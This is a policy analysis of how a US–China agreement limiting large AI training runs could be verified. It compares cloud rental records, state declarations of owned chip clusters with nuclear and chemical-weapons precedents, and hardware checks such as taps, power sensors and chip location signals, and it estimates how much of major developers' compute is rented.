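The most serious weakness of this view is that Washington can end the rentals that produce the records. Moonshot's search for chips in November 2026 shows how quickly a rental can end. Early that month, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company wanted remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot also had a deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, worth $150 million, but dropped it in the week that Washington announced the rule. At the price per chip in Tencent's deal, and assuming contracts of similar length, that money would have rented about 1,900 chips, and an Indonesian provider would have metered every hour of their use.

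Some of this work may move to China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers, or only 256 chips at the usual eight per server, though Moonshot disputes the documents. A rental in China still produces a customer record, but the provider answers to the Chinese government. If the provider obtained the chips in breach of American export controls, it also has its own reason to hide the record from foreign inspectors.

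A cancelled rental does not always lead to a training run in China, because the developer may not find enough chips there. The Information reports that Moonshot does not have enough advanced Nvidia chips for K4, a planned and much larger successor to K3. For now the rule may delay models like K4, which its drafters seem to want. Chinese chipmakers could make up the shortage over several years.

If State B can no longer rent its 200,000 chips abroad and replaces half of them with owned clusters at home, its total capacity falls from 700,000 chips to 600,000, and inspectors' coverage falls from 50% to 25%. Washington would have slowed its rival's AI development but made the development that continued harder to check.

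How far this happens depends partly on which licences the bureau grants. If it approves most existing rentals, the records will continue, and the new ownership checks will make them more informative because developers will find it harder to hide behind front companies. If it refuses most, the best outside evidence about Chinese training could start to disappear in February 2027, before the two governments have begun to negotiate an agreement that might use it.

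## The view that states should declare the clusters they own

A declaration would cover AI chips whether or not anyone rents them. On this view, the United States and China should each list every cluster above a certain size on its territory or under its control. The American list would include the clusters Google uses to train its own models, and the Chinese list would include those of a government laboratory. Both governments would have the same duty, and neither could reduce it by moving work out of the cloud.

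The list would also include some Chinese clusters abroad. If Moonshot owned its servers in Thailand, China would have to declare them, because a Chinese company controls them. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would require each country to declare the clusters within its jurisdiction, which would work if nearly every country joined, as MIRI hopes. A two-country agreement would also have to require China to list what its companies own in Thailand.

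### From the size threshold to the first list

Negotiators would have to decide how large a cluster must be before a state has to declare it. MIRI's draft covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It sets the limit this low because it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the reference agreement. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take almost 500 years to reach 10²⁶, so the reference agreement could exempt clusters of this size.

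Baker and colleagues start with a minimum cluster size of "thousands" of high-end chips, but suggest that hundreds of thousands might be more practical because leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. The higher figure would be too high for the reference agreement, because 32,000 H100s can finish a training run at the agreement's threshold in 90 days. Harack and colleagues want checks to cover small data centres too, since several linked together might share a training run. The examples below use 1,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

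MIRI's draft asks for each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also written at MIRI, add the owner, whose name would change in the register with each sale. It would make sense to include the power supply too, because it limits how many chips a site can run. An entry might look like this (the cluster is invented):

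| Item | Entry | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and a building plan | Visit the site |
| Owner and operator | An AI developer and its data-centre subsidiary | Read contracts and company registers |
| Chips | 20,000 H100s, with serial numbers | Count the racks and check a sample of numbers |
| Power | 24 megawatts | Look at the grid connection and meters |
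| Network | One fast network inside, one fast link to another site | Trace the cables |

The power figure is based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. If this site had a 60-megawatt connection, an inspector would want to know what used the other 36 megawatts, which could run another 30,000 H100s.

Under MIRI's draft, states would have 120 days to hand over the first list and would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors had certified its destruction, since the owner might otherwise write it off, repair it and use it somewhere else. MIRI also considers collecting the first list in stages, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more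 time to hide them.

MIRI's plan goes much further than a list, since it would move small clusters into monitored facilities and put inspectors there. But it also outlines a milder early stage, much closer to the reference agreement, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of their data centres and notify each other of major training runs.

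Baker and colleagues ask for less information about the chips and more about their use. They don't consider a list of individual chips strictly necessary, though it would make checking easier. They want the declarations of use to include finished models, training data and code. Because this is some of a developer's most valuable information, they would have computers check it without showing it to foreign inspectors.

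### Comparing the list with other records

Chipmakers and distributors know whom they sold to. MIRI suggests collecting their sales records for the past few years and comparing them with the list. Foreign inspectors would look only at samples. If the records show that buyers in one state acquired 600,000 H100-equivalents but its list accounts for 560,000, the missing 40,000 might be in small clusters that nobody has to declare, or in a secret data centre.

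The comparison would probably work less well in China. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country, and the original sales records would place those chips elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a state could also avoid leaving traces in customs data by using older chips or making its own.

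Cloud records can help check the number of chips in an entry. A cluster of 20,000 chips can supply 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the provider billed its customers for 50 million, it must have had at least 3,100 more chips than the entry shows.

### What an inspector learns from a sample

Checking a declaration involves two separate questions: whether it describes the listed clusters accurately (correctness) and whether it lists every cluster it should (completeness).

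Suppose a state declares 40 clusters, and an inspector chooses some at random and visits them at short notice. Assume, generously, that a visit always reveals a false entry, such as a cluster with 10,000 more chips than the state declared. If *f* of the 40 entries are false and the inspector makes *n* visits, the chance of missing all the false ones is

C(40 − *f*, *n*) ÷ C(40, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The table gives the chance of finding at least one violation.

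| Violation | 10 visits | 20 visits | 38 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false entry | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| 4 false entries | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 8 false entries | 92% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Any number of unlisted clusters | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling works well against a state that falsifies many entries, but to be fairly sure of catching a single false entry, the inspector has to visit almost every site. That is still feasible when there are only 40.

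The inspector can sample inside each cluster too. If 200 of the 20,000 chips listed in an entry are missing, checking 300 of the serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of noticing. To find extra chips, the inspector has to pick racks on the floor and look for their chips on the list.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but says it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. A state could therefore bring chips in for an inspection and remove them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras where inspections would be too infrequent to catch this.

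None of this helps with the bottom row of the table, because the inspector chooses sites from the list and so can never select an unlisted cluster. Even 40 visits that find nothing wrong shouldn't make the inspector any more confident that the list is complete, because a state with a secret cluster would have good reason to keep its declared ones in order.

Harack and colleagues see a partial answer in the limited supply of chips. The more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. But inspectors would need a very accurate estimate of the total. If the estimate of 600,000 chips could be wrong by 10%, the true number might be as high as 660,000. That leaves up to 100,000 chips unlisted, enough for three simultaneous 90-day runs at the threshold. To rule out even one hidden cluster of 32,000 chips, inspectors would need to know the total to within about 5%, and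 legal clusters below 1,000 chips would add to the uncertainty.

### Iraq, South Africa and the Additional Protocol

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct and still prove little.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared its nuclear material. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared material where Iraq said it was. At the same time, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the complex the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they did not routinely enter. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN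 Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

The IAEA's agreements already applied to all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, but routine inspections covered only agreed points inside declared facilities. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, though it had never used that power to look for a secret plant.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept on top of their existing safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it in full declares far more, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes at two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and can take environmental samples. The United States and China both have versions in force, but as recognised nuclear powers they don't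 have to open their weapons programmes.

An AI agreement could similarly require states to declare more than their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction. That would help if a secret cluster were next to a declared one, as with the nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha. A cluster on a separate site would be harder to find, and they note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

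Inspectors can sometimes reasonably judge whether a declaration is complete, as they did in South Africa. The country built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in July 1991. That autumn it declared its nuclear material, including the enriched uranium from the bombs, without saying that the bombs had existed. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much uranium it could have produced. An early calculation suggested a discrepancy, but after more work they concluded that the figures were consistent. President de Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993, and the inspectors then examined the weapons programme. Later that year the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

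This took about two years, even though the programme was small and the government had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. The United States and China would be declaring clusters that they still use to compete with each other. Inspectors could look for similar evidence in purchase contracts, delivery records and electricity bills, but they would need it from a whole industry, and much of it would be commercially sensitive.

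### Private and state plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most AI chips belong to private companies, which makes the Chemical Weapons Convention a closer precedent in some ways. The convention requires each country to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It also covers commercial plants that produce certain chemicals above set quantities, whether a company or the state owns them.

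The threshold for declaring a plant depends on how dangerous the chemical is and how widely industry uses it. Industry uses phosgene to make plastics, so a plant has to appear on the list only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. For BZ, an incapacitating drug, the threshold is one kilogram. Negotiators could vary the threshold for AI clusters in the same way, for example by setting a lower one for chips joined by a network fast enough for large training runs.

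A government can declare privately owned chemical plants only if their owners report to it. MIRI points to the 1998 US law that, together with Commerce Department regulations, brought American companies into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI clusters would need a similar law. The executive order that once required American companies to report large clusters is no longer in force.

According to MIRI, countries have declared 97 former weapons plants under the convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. But the duty to declare did not guarantee complete lists. Syria joined in 2013 and then amended its declaration many times as inspectors found gaps.

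### Would a list help an enemy choose targets?

A government might reasonably worry about giving a rival the coordinates of its most important data centres. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The two countries exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under the START I treaty of 1991. Baker and colleagues add that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk to data centres.

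The comparison is only partly reassuring. Both superpowers kept missile submarines at sea, and the treaty did not reveal where they were, so a strike on the listed bases would not have disarmed either side. A country with nearly all its computing power at listed sites would have no such reserve. MIRI's plan makes this worry more concrete, because MIRI counts it as an advantage that other countries could more easily disable chips concentrated in fewer places.

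A better reply is that the other side already knows where the biggest sites are. Harack and colleagues point out that a declaration reveals nothing new if intelligence agencies have already found everything in it. MIRI thinks agencies can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A declaration would therefore mainly expose smaller sites and any military ones. For those, Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in monitored containers that the owner could move to undisclosed locations.

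### Could owners split their clusters?

If the duty to declare starts at 1,000 chips, an owner could avoid it by building many clusters of 999. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state will be able to link scattered clusters into one training run. If this made the run 30% more expensive, they think a government determined to cheat would still pay for it. A 90-day run at the threshold would then need about 42,000 H100s, or about 42 clusters small enough to go undeclared.

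The drafts try to prevent this by defining a cluster broadly. MIRI counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a link faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. It also forbids owners from splitting clusters to avoid declaring them. Baker and colleagues count all the chips one organisation controls, even if they are in different places. They also suggest setting the threshold at half the size that would cause concern, because a state might combine several small violations.

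These rules would stop a company that looks for loopholes but intends to obey the law. A state that had decided to cheat could ignore them and put each cluster in the name of a different front company. A lower threshold would make that harder. At MIRI's figure of 16 chips, the same run would need about 2,600 separate sites, and many people would have to keep quiet about them. But a threshold that low would also put many universities and small companies on the list, which would reduce their privacy somewhat and give inspectors far more entries to check.

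### Does a list of chips say anything about their use?

A declaration of 20,000 H100s would show how much training the owner could have done with them, though not what the owner actually did. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would need about four years for a training run at the threshold, so inspectors could largely ignore it unless it had a fast link to other clusters. Scher and Thiergart propose sorting sites by this capacity, so that the more intrusive checks apply to those capable of a large run.

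For the remaining sites, inspectors would have to match chip-hours to declared work very precisely. The 560,000 chips on the example list could supply about 1.2 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and a forbidden run takes 69 million, or less than 6% of that. Even if inspectors accounted for 90% of the total, they could not rule out a forbidden run.

Researchers are working on better ways to check declared use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording timestamped hashes of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. These short codes would reveal any later change to the data. If inspectors doubted a declared job, the owner would have to show that it matched the recorded traffic. The proposal explicitly excludes undeclared clusters, since inspectors can only monitor connections at data centres they know about.

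## The view that checks should follow chips instead of customers

A power meter on a server rack works the same way whether the chips belong to a cloud provider, Google or a Chinese government laboratory. On this view, an agreement should therefore rely on checks attached to the chips or the buildings that house them, not on customer records. Such checks could also show how owners use the chips they declare.

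Baker and colleagues examine three technical ways to check how owners use declared clusters. The chips can log their own work, separate devices can record the traffic between chips, or sensors can check whether power use matches the owner's declared activity.

### Chips that log their own work

A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software. An agreement could require software that records each job and signs the record with a secret key inside the chip. An inspector might use the record to confirm, for example, that a cluster produced a certain model from certain code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed program on encrypted material and see only the result. The inspector could learn, without seeing the model, that a training run had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

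This method could reveal more than the other two because it observes the computation directly. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

Companies mostly use Confidential Computing to hide a customer's work from the cloud provider. Under an agreement, it would need to be much more secure, because the chip's owner might be a government with physical access and plenty of time to look for flaws. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

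### Devices that record traffic

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Inspectors could use taps to randomly sample the traffic between chips and compare it with what the declared job should produce. Engineers could add some taps to existing clusters, but tapping every link between chips would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. The cluster's owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the encryption key.

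Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, builds the idea of hashing a data centre's traffic into a full design for rival states that trust none of each other's chips:

1. A tap on the link between a group of servers and the outside world sends the inspectors only hashes, and the owner keeps the traffic itself.
2. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
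3. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the job and check it against the rules. The owner, the inspectors and a third party each supply one group of the computers.
4. If the groups agree, they release a short result, such as whether the job complied.

Random checks would work well if a forbidden run left enough evidence in the traffic. A run at the threshold would use about 6% of the computing that the 560,000 chips in the earlier declaration could do in 90 days. If each check covered an equal amount of work and never missed a violation, 50 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding the run.

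Training may not leave much evidence, since a large run sends little data outside its cluster. Inspectors would need to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its internal links, which carry far more data. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on how companies use finished models, and auditing the models themselves until methods for checking training are ready. That would postpone the main question in the reference agreement.

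The complete system is still only a design, but many of its parts exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to tap and record trading traffic in Frankfurt, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya has also reproduced the output of a small language model exactly, as the computers in step 3 would need to do to check the original chips' work. A commenter objected that exact reruns would be much harder for training than for using a finished model.

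### Sensors that measure power

Power sensors reveal less about a job, but they don't require access to its data. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared jobs should have used and check whether actual use was higher. They would also look for jobs that took suspiciously long, since an owner could run forbidden work alongside a declared job and blame the delay on inefficient software. Inspectors could rerun random segments of the declared jobs on computers they trusted to confirm that the jobs were real.

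The estimates would be imprecise. If they could be wrong by 10%, the operator of a 400,000-chip cluster could hide the work of 40,000 chips, more than enough to complete a training run at the threshold in 90 days. With a 100,000-chip cluster, the operator could hide the work of only 10,000 chips, and the same run would take about 290 days.

Checks based on power use are probably the closest to existing practice, because cloud providers already commonly measure it. But inspectors would want meters that the owner couldn't alter. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Researchers still have to work out how to predict a job's power use reliably.

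### Chip registries and location checks

All three methods depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Cankaya calls tracking them a very important problem but leaves it outside the design.

A chip registry would add to the declared list by following each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, tracking chips is better than tracking data centres, partly because the supply chain for advanced chips has few producers and is easier to secure.

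Location checks could help keep the registry accurate. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, an exchange with a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

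A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. But MIRI warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake its location, for instance by having a device in Singapore reply in the chip's place. A chip with no outside connection can't reply at all, so inspectors would have to visit it.

Location checks seem closer to general use than logging or taps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites Reuters' sources as saying that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already uses something similar to track its own AI chips. If so, the technique works on clusters a company owns, at least when the owner cooperates. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, reports working prototypes on H100s.

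### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make checks on exported chips compulsory. It was introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. The committee's March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. The department could choose location signals or periodic visits, among other methods. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require visits to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

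The bill had not become law by mid-November. It was then one of three chip bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman wrote that the final text was due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

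The bill would be a very lopsided basis for an agreement with China. It covers only chips that leave the United States, so Beijing would learn nothing about Google's clusters in Iowa. An optional clause would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could help verify a treaty. The record could help Washington check China, but China would need a matching record of chips inside the United States to do the same.

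### Would the checks treat both countries equally?

An international registry could include chips that stay in the United States, but if it relied on American companies' sales records, it would still miss chips that Huawei designs and sells in China. Suppose 300,000 of State B's 500,000 chips come from Nvidia and 200,000 from Huawei. The registry could list at most 60% of them. If the Huawei chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete six 90-day runs at the threshold simultaneously. If State A bought only from American companies, the registry could list all of its chips.

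In practice, a registry of chip sales would not cover every cluster in the United States either. Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, and when it uses them itself there is no sale to record. Customer records miss some company-owned clusters for much the same reason.

Starting the registry at the factory would be better. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's and Google's AI chips, so its production records would help track both. To count Huawei's chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Beijing would have to reveal how many advanced chips it could make, which Washington would like to know when setting export controls.

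Logs from the chips could create another imbalance, because many Chinese clusters use American-designed chips but few American clusters use Chinese ones. The US government might have some confidence in a log from an Nvidia chip in China, but China would have less reason to trust one from an Nvidia chip in Virginia, since both the chip's designer and its owner would answer to the US government. Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because each side could build its own or examine the other's.

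### Trusting devices in sensitive sites

Taps and sensors would sit in the buildings where companies and governments keep their most valuable models. A rival could design them to steal information or damage the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Owners could also restrict what the devices send out.

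In Cankaya's system, a glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors. The owner calculates the same hashes and checks that the tap has sent nothing else. The owner's equipment then forwards the signal at irregular intervals so that the tap can't hide a message in the timing. But a malicious device could still reveal one bit of information by deliberately returning a wrong result, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

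These precautions require inspectors to examine the data centre's wiring and continuously monitor who enters and which machines they touch. A government might allow this much access at a commercial site but refuse it at a military one.

Some designs go further and let inspectors disable chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless inspectors regularly confirmed their compliance. Even a secret cluster could become useless if it contained such chips. But whoever controlled the confirmations could also cripple a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Beijing has some reason to worry about American intentions. In 2025, Foster planned to propose rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

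### The case for using cloud records first

Supporters of cloud records can reply that providers already collect them, while the hardware methods need years of development. Baker and colleagues agree that many of the technologies they describe still have to be built or thoroughly tested. They also report little funding, with $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2–10 million for related work announced in 2025. The two views share a supporter in Lennart Heim, who co-wrote both of the main cloud proposals and Baker and colleagues' paper.

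The reply is convincing for logs, taps and sensors, but less so for site visits, which MIRI thinks could begin almost immediately. Before cloud records could be used, governments would also have to agree on who could read them, protect them from tampering and require providers to share them.

| | Customer records | Checks on chips and buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rented chips only | Rented and owned chips, if inspectors know where they are |
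| Readiness | Providers already keep them, but the two governments have no system for sharing them | Visits could begin soon; location checks have prototypes; logs, taps and sensors need more work |
| Intrusion | Inspectors learn who rented chips, how many and for how long | Inspectors need access to buildings and may install devices, but the design can keep models and data hidden |

An agreement could begin with cloud records and visits, then add devices as engineers finish testing them. Until the devices were in place, inspectors would know how many chip-hours were used on rented clusters but only how many chips were in owned ones. If American developers rented a larger share of their computing power than Chinese developers did, inspectors would learn more about American training during that period, which is the imbalance this approach is supposed to remove.

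## Where frontier training takes place

At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most computing power rented roughly half of it. Chinese developers also rent some of their chips and own others, but the proportions are much harder to estimate. The claim that American developers rent their chips while Chinese developers own theirs is therefore only partly right.

The research institute Epoch AI has the most detailed American figures in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It counts the chips each developer could use, regardless of who owned them. The table gives its estimates for the end of 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

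| Developer | Total | Rented | Held by its own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Little or none | Nearly all |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 0.09 (0–0.28) | 0.89 (0.53–1.52) |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | At most 0.06 (0.03–0.12) | At least 0.55 (0.55–0.71) |

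OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents and rented about 3.1 million of them. The rented share would be about 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of their ranges and the other three at the top, and about 64% in the opposite case, though neither extreme is likely.

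These totals are only a rough guide to coverage because they include chips that run finished models for users, and some of the chips may be in places too small or too poorly connected for a large training run.

### How Epoch estimates OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI has disclosed how much power its data centres can use: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips in four steps:

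1. It decides what the figure measures. It gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the computing equipment alone, and a 10% chance that OpenAI included cooling and other building loads. In the second case, the power for computing would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
2. It allows for rounding and other errors, which gives a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts.
3. It works out which chips OpenAI added each year. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so its additions should resemble Nvidia's overall sales, with a delay of about three months for installation.
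4. It divides the power by what each type of chip needs. An H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1,450 watts. A GB200, a type of Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s.

A total of 1,950 megawatts would run about 1.34 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.36 million H100s. OpenAI had a mixture of chips, and the estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents falls between those two figures.

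A second method starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million, close to the first method's estimate. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

This is the best-documented estimate for either of the two big renters, but it is far too rough for checking compliance. Its 90% range spans 940,000 H100-equivalents, about 29 times the number required for a 90-day training run at the threshold.

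### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The main evidence for Anthropic's total capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. It may have paid less per chip, or added much of its capacity late in the year.

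Amazon built the Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary training partner", so at least some of Anthropic's most important training takes place on rented chips.

Google's total computing capacity is clearer than DeepMind's share of it. The company owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running. Its finance chief said around half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models used 35% of the cloud capacity and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, but thinks anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible.

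DeepMind's share of the cloud half consists mostly of Gemini models that Google runs for business customers. These customers pay to use a model rather than to rent particular chips, so an inspector could not work out from their bills how many chips Google had used.

Meta was running about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of its own, and its AI lab used roughly half of them. Meta used most of the rest to select posts and advertisements for its social media users. It could move chips between these uses without creating a customer record, so all 1.7 million are outside the records, not just the lab's 0.9 million.

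According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers in the table probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Tesla, which isn't one of them, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. If these were all in one cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. Meta built a single cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, which could complete the same run in 29 days. The United States therefore has at least one in-house cluster, and probably several, large enough for a run of this size that wouldn't appear in a cloud provider's customer records.

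### Colossus 1 and the growth of renting

A cluster can move quickly from one category to another. xAI built Colossus 1 near Memphis, Tennessee, and by the end of 2025 it held about 230,000 Nvidia chips, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that xAI used all of them itself. If so, nobody had a customer record of their use.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The lease runs until May 2029, according to Forkast. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, now has a customer, a contract and invoices for chips previously recorded only in the company's internal logs. The site can supply about 600 million chip-hours in 90 days, nearly nine times what a run at the threshold needs. But if the fee doesn't depend on usage, the invoices won't show how many of those hours Anthropic used.

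Epoch AI estimates that even after the rental, xAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, roughly twice its in-house capacity six months earlier, as SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time. Customer records went from covering none of the two sites to covering about a fifth, while the number of chips outside those records doubled.

Google and Meta are renting more as well. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, for $920 million a month. Meta has signed deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that should together cost $7–8 billion a year once all the chips are running. At the price Epoch AI assumes, about $1.34 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would pay for at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 90,000 at the end of 2025.

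### Are OpenAI and Anthropic buying chips?

Both companies reportedly want their own computing power, and Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to the prospectus for its share sale.

Anthropic has so far spent little on owning its computing infrastructure. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts its computing bill for the same six months at $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research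 and development and less than a third to serving customers. Cloud providers' records of Anthropic's use would therefore mainly concern research and development, the kind of work an agreement on training is about.

One of Anthropic's arrangements falls between renting and owning. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows money from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and investors can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The lease presumably states how many chips Anthropic has and for how long, so it would count as a customer record on a literal reading. But a company set up to hold equipment and debt has little reason to track how the chips are used, so the only detailed logs might belong to Anthropic or to whoever runs the building.

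Negotiators would have to decide whether such a company counts as a cloud provider, and their decision could determine whether the checks cover a large amount of computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's planned commitments include more than $160 billion for TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, $111 billion for Google Cloud and $110 billion for Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI may move in the same direction. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Broadcom are developing 10 gigawatts of custom chips, more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Whether use of these chips creates customer records will depend on whether OpenAI or a cloud company owns and runs them.

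### What Chinese job postings show

Chinese developers disclose less about their computing power, but they still have to describe the jobs they advertise. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026.

Chinese AI start-ups rent computing power from Chinese cloud providers and are also building data centres. Moonshot was looking for staff to buy cloud computing, procure data centres and coordinate its use of both. MiniMax was hiring people to build its own data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a job running one in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba and ByteDance have operated data centres for years and also rent computing power to other companies.

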